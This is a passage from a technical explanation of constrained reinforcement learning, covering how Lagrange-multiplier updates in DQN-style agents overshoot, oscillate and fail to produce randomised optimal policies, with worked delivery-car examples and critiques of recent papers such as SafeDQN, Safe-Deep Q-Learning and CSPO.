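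### SafeDQN and SafeDSR in one, two and three rooms

Girstl and colleagues (2026) tested SafeDQN and SafeDSR in mazes of one, two and three rooms. The agent observes its exact position and moves up, down, left or right, with a step length that varies slightly at random. Marked cells lie on the direct route. All agents trained for 500,000 steps with a budget of 5 and ten random seeds. SafeDQN and SafeDSR took random actions with a probability that fell from 1 to ε = 0.25. For comparison, they also trained eleven policy-gradient methods from the OmniSafe library, several of which also use Lagrange multipliers.

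The main measure is the safe-goal rate, the share of episodes in which the agent reaches the goal at a cost of at most 5. In the one-room maze, SafeDQN and SafeDSR ended at about 70%, while two methods with PID control exceeded 80%. PID control adds terms for the current excess cost and its rate of change to the dual update. Only SafeDSR passed 60% in the two-room maze, and only SafeDSR passed 30% in the three-room maze. The table gives the total number of safe goals during training and the final reward and cost in the two-room maze. Each figure is an average over the middle half of the ten runs.

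| Agent | Safe goals, one room | Safe goals, two rooms | Safe goals, three rooms | Final reward, two rooms | Final cost, two rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDQN | 8,164 | 98 | 0 | −4.9 | 3.2 |
| SafeDSR | 3,792 | 2,138 | 682 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| TRPO-PID | 6,899 | 0 | 0 | −10.0 | 0.0 |
| CPPO-PID | 5,767 | 0 | 0 | −10.0 | 0.3 |
| IPO | 3,467 | 9 | 0 | −6.4 | 16.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1,012 | 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 36.7 |
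| RCPO | 448 | 4 | 0 | 0.7 | 35.7 |

A reward of −10 means that the agent wandered for all 1,000 steps without reaching the goal. The PID methods got this reward in two rooms, where they met the budget but didn't do the task. PPO-Lagrangian and RCPO reached the goal but walked through the marked cells, using about seven times the budget. About half of the SafeDQN runs failed to reach the goal, including all ten in each of three rooms.

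The safe-goal rate is stricter than the limit used in training. In one room, SafeDQN's average cost was 5.2, close to the budget of 5, yet about 30% of its episodes failed the test. Some failures are expected because λ holds the average near 5, which leaves some episodes above it. The rate also includes exploration moves, which were random and made up a quarter of the total, so the greedy policies may have been safer than the rate implies. Agents that finish quickly can collect more safe goals because they fit more episodes into 500,000 steps. This explains how SafeDQN could collect twice as many safe goals as SafeDSR in one room with a similar final rate.

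Girstl and colleagues write that only SafeDSR consistently reaches the goal in the larger mazes with an average cost below 5. Their detailed figures support this for two rooms but not for three, where the average cost was 5.8 over the middle runs and 26.0 over all ten, so at least one run went far over the budget. The final reward in three rooms was −2.7, which means many episodes still ended without reaching the goal.

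Girstl and colleagues attribute SafeDQN's poor results in the two-room maze to slow learning. They report that it reached a much higher safe-goal rate there with enough additional training, whereas five times as many steps made no significant difference to the policy-gradient methods. Their explanation is that SafeDQN has to relearn its values whenever λ changes, while SafeDSR learns the costs separately. In tests without marked cells, where no penalty was changing, SafeDQN reached the goal more often than SafeDSR in every maze, with 7,518 goals against 4,702 in the three-room maze, which supports this explanation.

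However, the comparison doesn't isolate that cause. Girstl and colleagues describe the form of the Q-function as the main difference between the agents, but the training settings also differ. SafeDSR makes ten updates for each one SafeDQN makes, with batches twice as large, a learning rate four times as high and a buffer two and a half times the size. Over training, it learns from about twenty times as many sampled transitions. SafeDQN's lower update rate may be enough for a fixed reward but too low for one that keeps changing. The experiment also omits an agent with two ordinary networks, one for reward and one for cost, so it can't show how much of SafeDSR's advantage comes from separating reward and cost and how much comes from sharing the successor features.

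The researchers tuned SafeDSR for this work and adapted SafeDQN to match, but left the policy-gradient methods from OmniSafe at their default settings. They acknowledge that those methods might do better with tuning. Some of the eleven are also nearly the same algorithm. For example, RCPO and the Lagrangian version of TRPO had identical safe-goal counts in all three mazes.

In a last experiment, Girstl and colleagues moved the marked cells after training. SafeDSR navigated around their new positions after retraining only its reward and cost weights, even when the safe and unsafe areas had almost swapped places. It did better if its feature network had also trained on random positions beforehand, since the agent had seldom visited the cells it used to avoid. But until M is retrained, it still describes the old policy, so the new cost values are those of the old behaviour. The experiment didn't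 include SafeDQN, so it doesn't measure how much faster SafeDSR adapts than SafeDQN.

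## Updating the multiplier during training

When a single network learns the penalised reward, every change in λ makes its estimates outdated, and SafeDQN changes λ after every episode. The dual update and the network form a feedback loop in which the agent's cost changes λ, λ changes the reward the network trains on, and the network's new estimates eventually change the agent's cost. That last step takes time, but λ keeps rising as long as the measured cost is over the budget, even if λ is already high enough and the network only needs more training at that value.

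### Overshoot

With a budget of 2 and a step size of 0.1, each short trip by the delivery car raises λ by 0.2 and each long trip lowers it by 0.1. λ first passes the crossing point of 4/3 after seven short trips, when it reaches 1.4. In the earlier calculation, the car switched routes immediately. If the network instead needs five more episodes to react, the car makes five more short trips and λ reaches 2.4. The car then makes eleven long trips before λ falls below 4/3, to 1.3. The same delay adds another five long trips, which lower λ to 0.8. Three short trips then bring λ back to 1.4, five more take it to 2.4, and the cycle repeats.

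Each full cycle has 8 short trips and 16 long ones, with an average cost of exactly 2. A designer who looked only at the average over the whole run would conclude that the car meets its budget. But the short trips come eight in a row, each at twice the budget, and if training happened to stop during one of those runs, the final policy would be infeasible. (Some cycling remains even when the network reacts at once.)

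In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) describe the problem in terms of control engineering, treating λ as the output of a controller that should hold the cost at the budget. The ordinary dual update is then integral control because, apart from the floor at zero, λ is the step size times the sum of all past excesses. This sum grows until the excess is gone, so λ peaks when the cost has just returned to the budget, well after the cost peaked. In their simulated robot example, λ lags the cost by a quarter of a cycle.

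Setting λ too high early in training may also do lasting harm. In one test in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, a simulated walking robot had to keep its average torque below 25%. With no penalty, it already met the limit, averaging 24.6% and earning a reward of 3,364. With an adjustable λ, it ended at 25.2% and earned only 592. λ may have risen while the untrained robot was over the limit, and the robot may have settled into a poor way of walking before λ came down.

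### Which cost to measure

The dual update to the multiplier depends on the cost of the current policy, so it can't use old transitions the way Q-learning does. Q-learning can train on them because its target doesn't depend on the policy that produced them.

Suppose λ stayed at zero until the car had made many short trips, and has now risen to 1.4. This time the network switches to long trips at once, but the dual update uses the average cost of the last ten trips. The first long trip lowers that average only from 4 to 3.7. The average stays over the budget for six long trips, and λ climbs to 1.97 even though the car is already driving safely. If the update instead averaged over a replay buffer that started with 1,000 short trips, the average would stay over the budget for 666 long trips, and λ would peak at about 68.

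In preliminary experiments, Roy and colleagues updated the multipliers very often on a large sample, much of it from earlier policies, and the multipliers overshot significantly and had trouble settling. They solved this by using only the most recent transitions. In their video-game arena, they updated the multipliers every 2,000 steps, using the last 2,000 steps. In a larger game world, they updated them after every step, using the last 5,000 steps and a learning rate 600 times smaller.

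Recent data are scarce, however, so estimates based on them are noisy. Suppose a limit allows collisions in 1% of episodes, and each update uses 20 episodes. An agent exactly at this limit has an 82% chance of finishing all 20 without a collision, so most updates would lower λ, and the occasional collision would raise it sharply. A small step size averages out this noise but slows the response to real changes in the collision rate.

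*Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG* (2020) updates λ using the cost of a past episode, drawn at random from a separate buffer of episode costs. The more episodes the buffer holds, the further this cost can lag behind the current policy. The update as printed subtracts the excess cost from λ, which would lower the penalty on an agent that is over its limit, so an implementation needs to add the excess instead.

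Exploration also distorts the measurement. If the car's greedy policy is the long route and it picks a random route with probability ε = 0.25, its average cost is 1.375 instead of 1. If its greedy policy is the short route, the average is 3.625 instead of 4. For the measured cost to average 2, the greedy policy can take the short route on only 28% of trips, compared with 33% without exploration. Once exploration stops, the car's average cost would be 1.83, leaving part of its budget unused.

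The distortion is much larger at the start of training, when ε is close to 1. A car that always picks its route at random has an average cost of 2.5, so λ rises by 0.05 per trip whatever the network has learned. After 100 such trips λ is about 5. If exploration then stopped, the car would have to make 37 long trips before λ fell below 4/3.

A designer can avoid this by running separate test episodes with the greedy policy and using only their costs in the dual update. This takes extra episodes, and the limit no longer covers what the agent does while exploring. That may not matter in a simulator, but a real car that passes a cyclist too closely does the same harm whether or not the action was random, so the dual update for a real car should include the costs of exploratory trips.

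### Slower updates, caps and delayed starts

The simplest way to reduce overshoot is to change λ more slowly. With a step size of 0.01, the delivery car needs 67 short trips to bring λ above 4/3, and λ reaches 1.44 after five more. It then swings between 1.28 and 1.44, whereas with a step size of 0.1 it swung between 0.8 and 2.4. But the car now makes 72 short trips before it first changes route, instead of 12. The later runs of eight short trips are no shorter, because the network still responds five episodes late. In a task with many policies between the two extremes, smaller swings in λ should at least mean smaller changes in behaviour.

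Theory supports updating λ more slowly than the policy. Borkar used multipliers in an actor-critic algorithm for CMDPs in 2005, and *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* proves convergence for updates on two timescales. Write η_λ(k) and η_θ(k) for the step sizes of the multiplier and the policy at update k. Each must have an infinite sum over all updates, so that shrinking steps don't stop the multiplier or the policy too early. Their squares must have a finite sum, so that the effect of noise dies out. The ratio η_λ(k)/η_θ(k) must go to zero. For example, η_λ = 1/k and η_θ = 1/k^0.6 meet all three conditions. Eventually λ hardly changes in the time the policy needs to adapt to it, so each dual update uses the cost of a policy that has almost converged for the current λ.

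The theorem guarantees only convergence to a fixed point. Showing that this point is feasible requires the further assumption that every local minimum of the expected cost lies within the limit, since otherwise the policy could get stuck at a minimum that exceeds it. The theorem doesn't apply to a DQN with constant learning rates, because the proof covers gradient updates to a policy and constant rates violate its step-size conditions. Stooke and colleagues point out that when the multiplier changes slowly, the agent may go through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

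A cap limits how far λ can overshoot. If the car's λ can't exceed 2, it stays at 2 during the five late episodes, and it then takes seven long trips instead of eleven to bring it below 4/3. But the cap has to be above the λ the problem needs, and that value can change. When roadworks raise the crossing point to 2, a car with a cap of 1.5 stays on the short route permanently.

A delayed start, as in SafeDQN, keeps λ from rising while the agent is still moving at random. However, nothing discourages violations during the delay, and by its end the replay buffer is full of them. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* reverses the roles of reward and cost, minimising effort subject to a minimum level of task success. An untrained agent can't succeed at the task, so the multiplier on success would climb from the start. The paper starts it at its upper limit instead, which also makes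 the agent learn the task before it learns to save effort.

### Several limits at once

With several limits, one multiplier can grow so large that the others and the reward no longer matter. Roy and colleagues prevent this by making all the weights add up to 1. Each limit k has a parameter z_k, which the dual update adjusts, and its weight is

λ_k = exp(z_k) / [ exp(a₀) + Σ exp(z_j) ]

with the sum over all limits j and a constant a₀ for the reward. The reward gets the remaining weight, λ₀ = 1 − Σ λ_k. For the delivery car, what matters is the ratio of the two weights, so the routes tie when the cost has a weight of 4/7 and the reward 3/7.

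This method kept training stable in the test described earlier, where an ordinary multiplier kept rising because the agent couldn't meet the limit. For the first 7.5 million steps, the limit required the agent never to touch the ground. The researchers then replaced it with a feasible one.

Normalisation can leave very little weight for the task. If a₀ is 0 and five limits each have z = 2, each limit has a weight of 0.195 and the reward has 0.026. In the arena, an agent with five limits learned to respect all of them but never learned to reach its goal. Roy and colleagues therefore added a sixth limit, that the agent reach its goal in 99% of episodes, and gave the reward the larger of its own weight and the new limit's weight. In the example, a z of 2 for the new limit would raise the reward's weight to 0.163. With this change, the agent reached its goal and met the other limits. The formula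 still never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the agent gives up some reward even for limits with unused budget.

### Responding to the current excess

Integral control reacts slowly because λ depends on the whole history of the cost. Stooke and colleagues add two terms, which makes it PID control (proportional, integral and derivative):

λ = max(0, K_I × sum of past excesses + K_P × current excess + K_D × latest change in the excess)

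The proportional term raises λ as soon as the cost exceeds the budget and removes that increase as soon as the cost falls back within it. The derivative term raises λ while the cost is still rising, possibly before it reaches the budget.

To see why the proportional term helps, suppose the car could gradually change its share p of short trips. Its reward is 6 + 4p, and its cost of 1 + 3p is 3p − 1 over the budget. If p and λ both follow the gradient of the Lagrangian, and α is the learning rate for λ, then

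dp/dt = 4 − 3λ and dλ/dt = α(3p − 1)

Differentiating the first equation and inserting the second gives

d²p/dt² = −9α(p − 1/3)

This is the equation of a weight on a spring without friction. The share p swings around its correct value of 1/3, and nothing slows it down. Adding K_P times the current excess to λ adds 3K_P dp/dt to its rate of change, and the equation becomes

d²p/dt² = −9α(p − 1/3) − 9K_P dp/dt

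The new term acts as friction, so the swings die out. Stooke and colleagues derive the general version of this result from work by Platt and Barr, who showed in 1988 that the ordinary update tends to oscillate. Stooke and colleagues also warn that the derivative term may cause instability.

The benefit is smaller for a greedy car that switches routes completely and reacts five episodes late. With K_I = 0.1, K_P = 0.3 and no derivative term, the car makes 9 short trips before its first switch instead of 12, and later runs of short trips last 6 trips instead of 8. But λ swings between 0.8 and 2.9, and a single short trip can raise it from 0.8 to 1.9. Because proportional control makes λ change faster but doesn't make the network learn faster, it suits a DQN with separate estimates of reward and cost better than one with a single penalised value, which the network has to relearn each time λ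 jumps.

The proportional term also passes noise straight to λ. If one trip's cost is 10 higher than usual and K_P = 0.3, this term alone raises λ by 3. Averaging the cost over several trips would reduce the jump but bring back some of the delay.

The augmented Lagrangian achieves a similar effect by subtracting a quadratic term, (ρ/2) max(0, J_c − d)², from the agent's objective. Near a policy with cost J_c, the agent then behaves as if the penalty weight were

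λ + ρ max(0, J_c − d)

With ρ = 0.3, this adds 0.6 to λ for the short route, the same as the proportional term above, and nothing for the long route. Stooke and colleagues prefer to change only the update for λ, because the quadratic term alters the agent's objective and can add a curvature term that counteracts the damping.

When the limit applies to an average total, a DQN can't learn the quadratic term as a reward, just as it can't learn a penalty on the excess alone. A designer can still compute the larger weight from measured costs and use it in place of λ. If the limit applies to single steps instead, the excess is known at each step, so its square can go directly into the target.

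### Safe-Deep Q-Learning

Peng and colleagues (April 2026) use quadratic terms this way in Safe-Deep Q-Learning, a DQN for wireless networks. It handles limits on totals, such as energy use, and limits g(s,a) ≤ 0 that apply at every step. With g⁺ for max(0, g) and one limit of each kind, its target is

y = r − λ[c − (1 − γ)d] − νg⁺ − (ρ/2)(g⁺)² + γ max Q(s′,a′)

After each episode, λ changes by the usual dual update with step size β, and ν changes as follows:

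ν ← ν + β × (average of g⁺)

Conditions that must hold exactly, such as one user per channel, have their own multiplier and quadratic term. ρ starts at 0.05, and the algorithm multiplies it by 1.1 at each increase, up to a maximum of 100,000.

Peng and colleagues call the term (1 − γ)d essential because it spreads the budget over the steps. But when all episodes have the same length, the term does not change the ranking of policies, just as it would not with a fixed penalty. If the agent can end an episode early, the term acts as a bonus for continuing.

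λ can fall again after an overshoot, but ν and ρ can't, because g⁺ is never negative and ρ only grows. After 153 increases ρ is at its maximum, and a violation of size 1 then subtracts 50,000 from the reward. A penalty that never falls makes some sense for limits that must hold at every step. It also exposes the network to the large, rare errors that make very high fixed penalties hard to learn from.

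The convergence claim assumes that rewards and costs are bounded. It also assumes that Slater's condition holds and that any policy whose total g is within its limit keeps the expected g within the limit at every step. Peng and colleagues admit that this last requirement looks strict, since a policy could normally offset a bad step with a good one. They suggest clipping g or restricting the set of policies to satisfy it.

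Given these assumptions, they prove that the best policy for the penalised problem meets the step limits as ρ goes to infinity. For totals, they prove that the cost keeps returning to the budget or coming arbitrarily close to it. The proof assumes each policy is the best one for the current multipliers, but a network in training may not have found that policy. Peng and colleagues also conclude that their design eliminates oscillation, but the result doesn't rule it out, because the delivery car that alternates between 8 short trips and 16 long ones also keeps returning to its budget.

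The text requires the multipliers' learning rate to be far below the network's, but lists 0.1 for the multipliers and 0.00002 for the network. The two rates apply to different quantities, so their ratio doesn't show which quantity changes faster. However, the multipliers change only once per episode or every 100 steps.

In the first test, five simulated drones serve as flying base stations. Each chooses its movements, radio channels and transmission power. The drones must stay 30 metres apart, conserve energy and deliver all their position warnings to one another. Peng and colleagues compared their agents with plain DQNs and with MAPPO-Lagrangian, a policy-gradient method, over 100 test episodes.

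| Agent | Distance violations | Warning messages delivered | Data rate (Mbps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQNs | 19.99% | 54% | 65 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 10% | 90% | 65.37 |
| Safe-Deep Q-Learning | 0% | 100% | 50 |

The zero in the first column comes from a fixed safety rule, not from the multipliers. The rule checks each movement and makes the drone hover if the movement would bring it too close to another drone. It also cuts transmission power if the drone exceeds its energy budget. A version trained without the rule learned to keep its distance, but only after some collisions. It also reached full message reliability, which the rule doesn't directly enforce, so the penalties probably helped there. Its data rate settled at 48 Mbps, compared with 55 Mbps with the rule.

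Peng and colleagues then used the agents trained with five drones in larger swarms. With ten drones, the probability that a drone tried to move too close to another, before the safety rule intervened, was only 0.001. But the probability of a successful broadcast fell to 0.52, because the drones had to share five channels. The penalties had shaped the policy for five drones and were not adjusted afterwards.

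The second test is an emergency network in which a base station reaches four rescue teams via a reflecting panel. It must use as little power as possible while giving each team a strong enough signal. Safe-Deep Q-Learning met the signal requirement in all 100 test episodes and a standard DQN in 81%, but Safe-Deep Q-Learning used 9.96 watts and the standard DQN 6.75. A method with a true failure rate of 3% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 100 episodes without a failure. The panel's elements may shift a signal but not amplify it. Every action available to the agent satisfies this limit, so the signal requirement was the only constraint it had to learn.

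Peng and colleagues attribute the advantage over MAPPO-Lagrangian partly to the replay buffer, which they say smooths out sudden penalties. This is plausible for violations that happen at random, because a batch of 1,024 transitions from a buffer of 50,000 mixes a few bad steps with many ordinary ones, whereas a policy-gradient method trains on its most recent experience.

The algorithm stores costs separately and calculates penalties when it samples, so a rise in ν or ρ immediately increases the penalty for every violation in the replay buffer. Replay therefore doesn't smooth changes in the multipliers. If the algorithm stored penalised rewards, the change would take effect gradually, but only because the network would be learning from old penalties. With 100 steps per episode, the buffer covers 500 episodes, and a delay of that length would make overshoot much worse. The experiments can't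 isolate the effect of replay, because MAPPO-Lagrangian also uses a different learning rule and learning rate and lacks the safety rule. Comparing Safe-Deep Q-Learning with larger and smaller buffers would be a better test.

### Oscillation in recent policy-gradient work

Delay and oscillation are still open problems for multipliers in 2026. *CSPO* (June 2026), which presents a policy-gradient method, describes a "dual-lag effect" in which agents are unsafe while λ is too small and overcautious once it has grown too large. Its remedy is a quadratic term whose strength depends on how sensitive the cost is to the policy's parameters θ. If g(θ) is the current excess and ∇g its gradient, the smallest change in θ that removes the excess has a length of about g/‖∇g‖. An excess of 2 needs a change of 0.5 where the gradient is 4, but a change of 4 where it is 0.5. CSPO therefore uses the effective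 weight

λ + κ max(0, g) / ‖∇g‖²

with κ between 0 and 1 (and a small constant in the denominator to avoid division by zero). The extra weight disappears once the policy is within its limit, so the solution of the constrained problem stays the same.

The paper compares several of the remedies above on simulated robot tasks, each with a cost limit of 25. In PointGoal and CarGoal, the robot must reach targets and avoid unsafe areas. In HalfCheetah and Hopper, it must run without going too fast. The table gives final reward and cost.

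| Task | Dual update alone (PPO-Lag) | PID control (CPPO-PID) | Quadratic term (APPO) | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 21.8, 22.0 | 6.4, 25.1 | 23.1, 24.3 | 23.8, 23.7 |
| CarGoal | 27.7, 26.8 | 6.2, 24.6 | 26.0, 25.0 | 27.1, 24.0 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,841, 24.6 | 2,798, 24.2 | 1,771, 23.1 | 2,008, 15.5 |
| Hopper | 607, 22.6 | 1,579, 21.4 | 1,230, 23.6 | 1,692, 7.1 |

PID control earned the most reward of these four methods on HalfCheetah but did badly on both navigation tasks, much as it did in the larger mazes of the SafeDQN experiment. CSPO did well on all four tasks, though it used one value of κ for navigation and another for running, whereas APPO used the same penalty factor for every task. CSPO still did not recover quickly from violations. On three running tasks, it took on average between 2.3 and 7.5 training epochs of 20,000 steps each, or roughly 47,000 to 149,000 steps,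 to return to its limit, depending on the task and the gradient.

CSPO's correction can't be applied directly to a DQN. A small change in a Q-network's parameters usually leaves the highest-valued action in each state unchanged, so the cost of the greedy policy doesn't change and ‖∇g‖ is zero. Where two actions tie for the highest value, the cost can jump, and the gradient doesn't exist there.

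## Why the right multiplier can still give the wrong policy

Under an average limit, the best policy may have to choose at random. With a budget of 2, for example, the delivery car should take the short route on one trip in three. A greedy Q-network can't do this, even if it learns instantly and λ is almost exactly right. Its policy is deterministic except at a tie, so it takes the short route on every trip or on none, and its behaviour jumps between the two as λ changes.

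### A cycle of three trips

Suppose the network always has the correct values for the current λ, and the step size is 0.1. After seven short trips, λ reaches 1.4, and the car soon starts repeating the same three trips.

| λ before the trip | Short route, 10 − 4λ | Long route, 6 − λ | Route taken | Cost | λ after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4.8 | 4.7 | Short | 4 | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | Long | 1 | 1.4 |
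| 1.4 | 4.4 | 4.6 | Long | 1 | 1.3 |

The average cost over the cycle is 2 and the average reward is 7.33, the most that any policy can earn within the budget. But the designer eventually has to stop training and save the network. A network saved at λ = 1.3 always takes the short route, which costs twice the budget. A network saved at 1.4 or 1.5 always takes the long route, which earns only 6 and leaves half the budget unused.

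A smaller step size doesn't help. At 0.01, λ cycles through 1.33, 1.35 and 1.34, all closer to 4/3, but the car still alternates between the same two policies in the same proportions. Averaging λ over the original cycle gives 1.4, and a car with that λ always takes the long route. At exactly 4/3, both routes are worth 4.67, so the choice depends on how the program breaks ties. If it picks the first action in its list, the car takes the same route every time. If it tosses a fair coin, the average cost is 2.5, which is over the budget. The car needs to take the short route with probability 1/3, and that probability can't be read from λ or the values of the two routes.

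The designer could instead keep the best saved network whose measured cost is within the budget. That policy earns 6 instead of 7.33, and another deterministic policy within the budget may earn more. Suppose a third route has a reward of 7 and a cost of 2, so it uses the budget exactly and earns more than the long route. Its penalised value is 7 − 2λ, which is higher than the short route's only if λ is above 1.5 and higher than the long route's only if λ is below 1. No λ satisfies both conditions, so the greedy car never takes this route.

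In longer tasks the jump can be much smaller. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* cites a result from Altman's book that, with n limits, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states. This follows from the linear programme for a CMDP, which has one equation per state and one inequality per limit. Some optimal solution has no more non-zero state-action frequencies than the programme has equations and inequalities combined, and each visited state needs at least one. With one limit, some optimal policy is therefore deterministic in all but at most one state. If the agent rarely reaches that state, a greedy network may come close to the best policy. The delivery car is an extreme case because one decision determines its whole cost.

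### Two states, left and right

In an example from the same blog post, even the correct probability depends on something outside the agent's action values. An agent in the left state can stay there, with no reward and no cost, or move to the right state, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state it can only stay, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, so episodes that start there can offset costs from other episodes. The budget is 0, and only the first step counts (γ = 0).

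Suppose 80% of episodes start in the left state, and the agent stays there with probability p. Then

expected reward = 0.8(1 − p) + 0.2

expected cost = 0.8(1 − p) − 0.2

If the agent stays with probability p, its cost is at most 0 when p is at least 0.75. Reward falls as p rises, so the best feasible policy stays with probability 0.75 and earns 0.4. An agent that always moves earns 1 but has a cost of 0.6. One that always stays is feasible but earns only 0.2, half as much as the best feasible policy.

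If a fraction β of episodes starts on the left, with β above 1/2, the best policy stays with probability (2β − 1)/β. This probability is 0.75 at β = 0.8 and 1/3 at β = 0.6. At β = 0.51, the best policy moves on about 96% of its visits to the left state and earns 0.98. The only feasible deterministic policy never moves and earns 0.49, the lowest reward of any policy.

In all these cases, moving from the left state has a reward value of 1 and a cost value of 1, and staying has 0 for both. The optimal λ is 1 for every β between 1/2 and 1, because the two actions tie at that value. So no formula that computes action probabilities from these values and λ can be right for every β. In an ordinary decision problem, one policy is best wherever the episode starts. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) uses a similar two-state example to show that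 this is no longer true under a constraint.

### What the optimal λ leaves open

Training an ordinary agent on r − λc can fail to solve the constrained problem even when λ is optimal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that knowing the optimal λ is enough. For any fixed reward, at least one optimal policy is deterministic. But in the two-state example with β = 0.8, no deterministic policy solves the constrained problem, so an agent can maximize r − λc without solving it. At λ = 1, the Lagrangian is 0.4 for every p, so the correct policy ties with all the others.

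The post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob picks each move with probability 1/3, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, but if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. She must also pick each move with probability 1/3 to leave him nothing to exploit. In the constrained problem, λ has Bob's role. A car that always takes the short route scores as well as any other at λ = 4/3, but raising λ would lower its score. The mixture that takes the short route on one trip in three has a cost equal to the budget, so changing λ doesn't affect its score.

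Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every solution of the constrained problem is among the best policies for the optimal λ, but some of those best policies may not solve the constrained problem. If only one policy is best at that λ, it must be the solution, and an agent that follows the dual update approaches it. With a budget of 5, for example, the car's optimal λ is 0 and the short route is the only best choice, so an ordinary Lagrangian DQN would find the right policy.

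Their main example, the monitoring problem, has three locations. From location 0 the agent must go to location 1 or location 2, and from either of those it can stay or return to 0. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of locations 1 and 2, and as much of the remaining time as possible in location 0. An agent that chooses between its two options with equal probability at every step spends a third of its time in each location, which is optimal.

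To turn this into a single reward, a designer would give a reward of 1 for each step in location 0, λ₁ for each step in location 1, and λ₂ for each step in location 2. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half its time in location 0 and so falls short of at least one requirement. If λ₁ is the larger weight and above 1, the agent stays in location 1 forever. If λ₂ is the larger weight and above 1, it stays in location 2. If both weights equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including the right one. No choice of weights therefore makes the agent prefer the right policy to all the wrong ones.

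### What a zero duality gap guarantees

Girstl and colleagues write that training on the penalised reward while updating λ is "guaranteed to converge to the optimal policy" with unlimited data, because CMDPs have zero duality gap. The delivery car is a counterexample, because its duality gap is zero and its network has exact values, but its policy keeps switching however many trips it makes. With smaller and smaller steps, λ converges to 4/3 and the average reward and cost over all trips converge to those of the best policy, but the policy itself still doesn't converge. Even if training found the solution, SafeDQN's greedy policy couldn't represent it.

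Their maze experiments can't confirm the claim, because they measured reward and cost during training, while λ was still changing and a quarter of the actions were random. The final figures are also averages over several runs. If the runs stopped at different points in their cycles, the average could be near the budget even if every saved network was well above or below it. Testing each saved network with λ fixed and exploration turned off would show how far its policy is from the budget.

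In *Learning When to Act*, the final version of the Lagrangian DQN violated the limit on the simulated quadrotor far more often than the best saved version, which suggests that the stopping point can matter considerably. Cycling or unstable training may have contributed to the difference, but a version picked for its good results will also usually look better than the last one.

### Searching for a deterministic policy

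Designers may have good reasons to want a deterministic policy. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* points out that it is hard to justify a system that decides at random what a customer sees or how a car drives. Controlling the pseudorandom numbers makes such decisions reproducible, but it doesn't make them easier to explain or make anyone accountable for them.

However, restricting the search to deterministic policies can make it much harder. The post shows that checking whether any deterministic policy is feasible is NP-hard. The proof uses a route-finding problem. Suppose a map has N junctions, one of them the depot, and a deterministic policy picks one street to follow from each junction. The car earns 1 each time it leaves the depot. If it returns every N steps, its discounted total is

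1 + γᴺ + γ²ᴺ + … = 1/(1 − γᴺ)

An upper and a lower limit can together force the total to equal this value. A deterministic policy meets both only if it first returns to the depot after exactly N steps. It can't repeat a junction on the way, because it would then loop forever and never reach the depot. So it must visit every junction exactly once. Deciding whether a map allows such a tour is NP-complete.

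With randomised policies and a shared discount factor, the same feasibility question is a linear programme, which a computer can solve efficiently. With a single limit, feasibility is also easy to check for deterministic policies, because one of them always has the lowest possible cost. Finding the best feasible deterministic policy can still be hard. The post cites a 1994 result by Filar and Krass that this is NP-hard in a class of problems where reward and cost are measured per step. These are worst-case results, and a particular task may be much easier.

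### Mixing saved networks

The simplest remedy is to save networks trained with different values of λ and choose among them at random. *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (Le, Voloshin and Yue, 2019) does this with fitted Q-iteration, an older algorithm related to DQN that learns from a fixed set of stored transitions. Fitted Q-iteration computes a target for every transition, fits a new Q-function to all the targets by regression, and repeats.

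Each round of their algorithm learns a policy for the current λ in this way. A second series of regressions then estimates that policy's reward and cost from the same data, using the action the policy would take in the next state instead of the best one. The algorithm adds the policy to an equally weighted mixture and adjusts λ. The printed formula for λ has the wrong sign and would lower the penalty when a limit is violated. Someone with access to the environment can skip the second series of regressions and measure each policy's cost directly.

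The algorithm stops when an upper and a lower bound on the best reward are close enough. In the delivery car example, the average λ after one cycle is 1.4. The dual function at that value is 7.4, so no feasible policy can earn more than 7.4. The mixture after that cycle meets the budget and earns 7.33. A designer would therefore know that the mixture is within 0.07 of the best possible reward, without knowing what the best policy is.

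Le and colleagues prove that the difference between the bounds falls to ω after at most

16B²G² log(m + 1)/ω²

rounds, where m is the number of limits, B caps the sum of the multipliers and G is the largest possible constraint cost. The proof assumes that each round finds the best policy for its λ. With B = 2, G = 4 and ω = 0.1, this allows about 71,000 rounds for the delivery car, each with its own full training run. The car's own cycle does better after three trips, so the formula can be far too pessimistic.

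The agent must draw a policy at the start of an episode and follow it to the end. Drawing again at every step would average the action probabilities instead of the frequencies, which could change the reward and cost. How often the agent draws also matters. If a delivery firm draws once for each car and installs the chosen network permanently, a third of its cars will always take the short route and use twice the budget, although the fleet as a whole meets it. If every car draws again before each trip, each one meets the budget in the long run.

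Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that a mixture requires storing every intermediate policy, and that any single policy in the mixture may violate the limit badly. The first objection is less serious for a DQN with one limit, because two networks can be enough. The designer saves one network from just below the crossing point and one from just above it, measures their costs, and mixes them so that the average cost equals the limit. For the delivery car, if p is the probability of taking the short route, 4p + 1(1 − p) = 2 gives p = 1/3. The second objection remains, because every trip by the short route still has a cost of 4, above the limit of 2.

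A DQN can use this remedy without any change to its training. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) study a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs. They prove that the average of the policies converges to a solution if the learning algorithm does well enough on each reward it receives. They note that tabular Q-learning can meet this requirement if it runs long enough and explores suitably, but for deep networks they say only that similar guarantees might hold.

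### λ as an input to the network

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead make λ part of the state. During training, their method samples many values of λ rather than following the dual update, and teaches the agent the best behaviour for each. In deployment, the network stays fixed, but the dual update runs continuously on measured costs and changes the λ that the network receives. On the road, the delivery car would then go through the three-trip cycle, taking the short route on every third trip.

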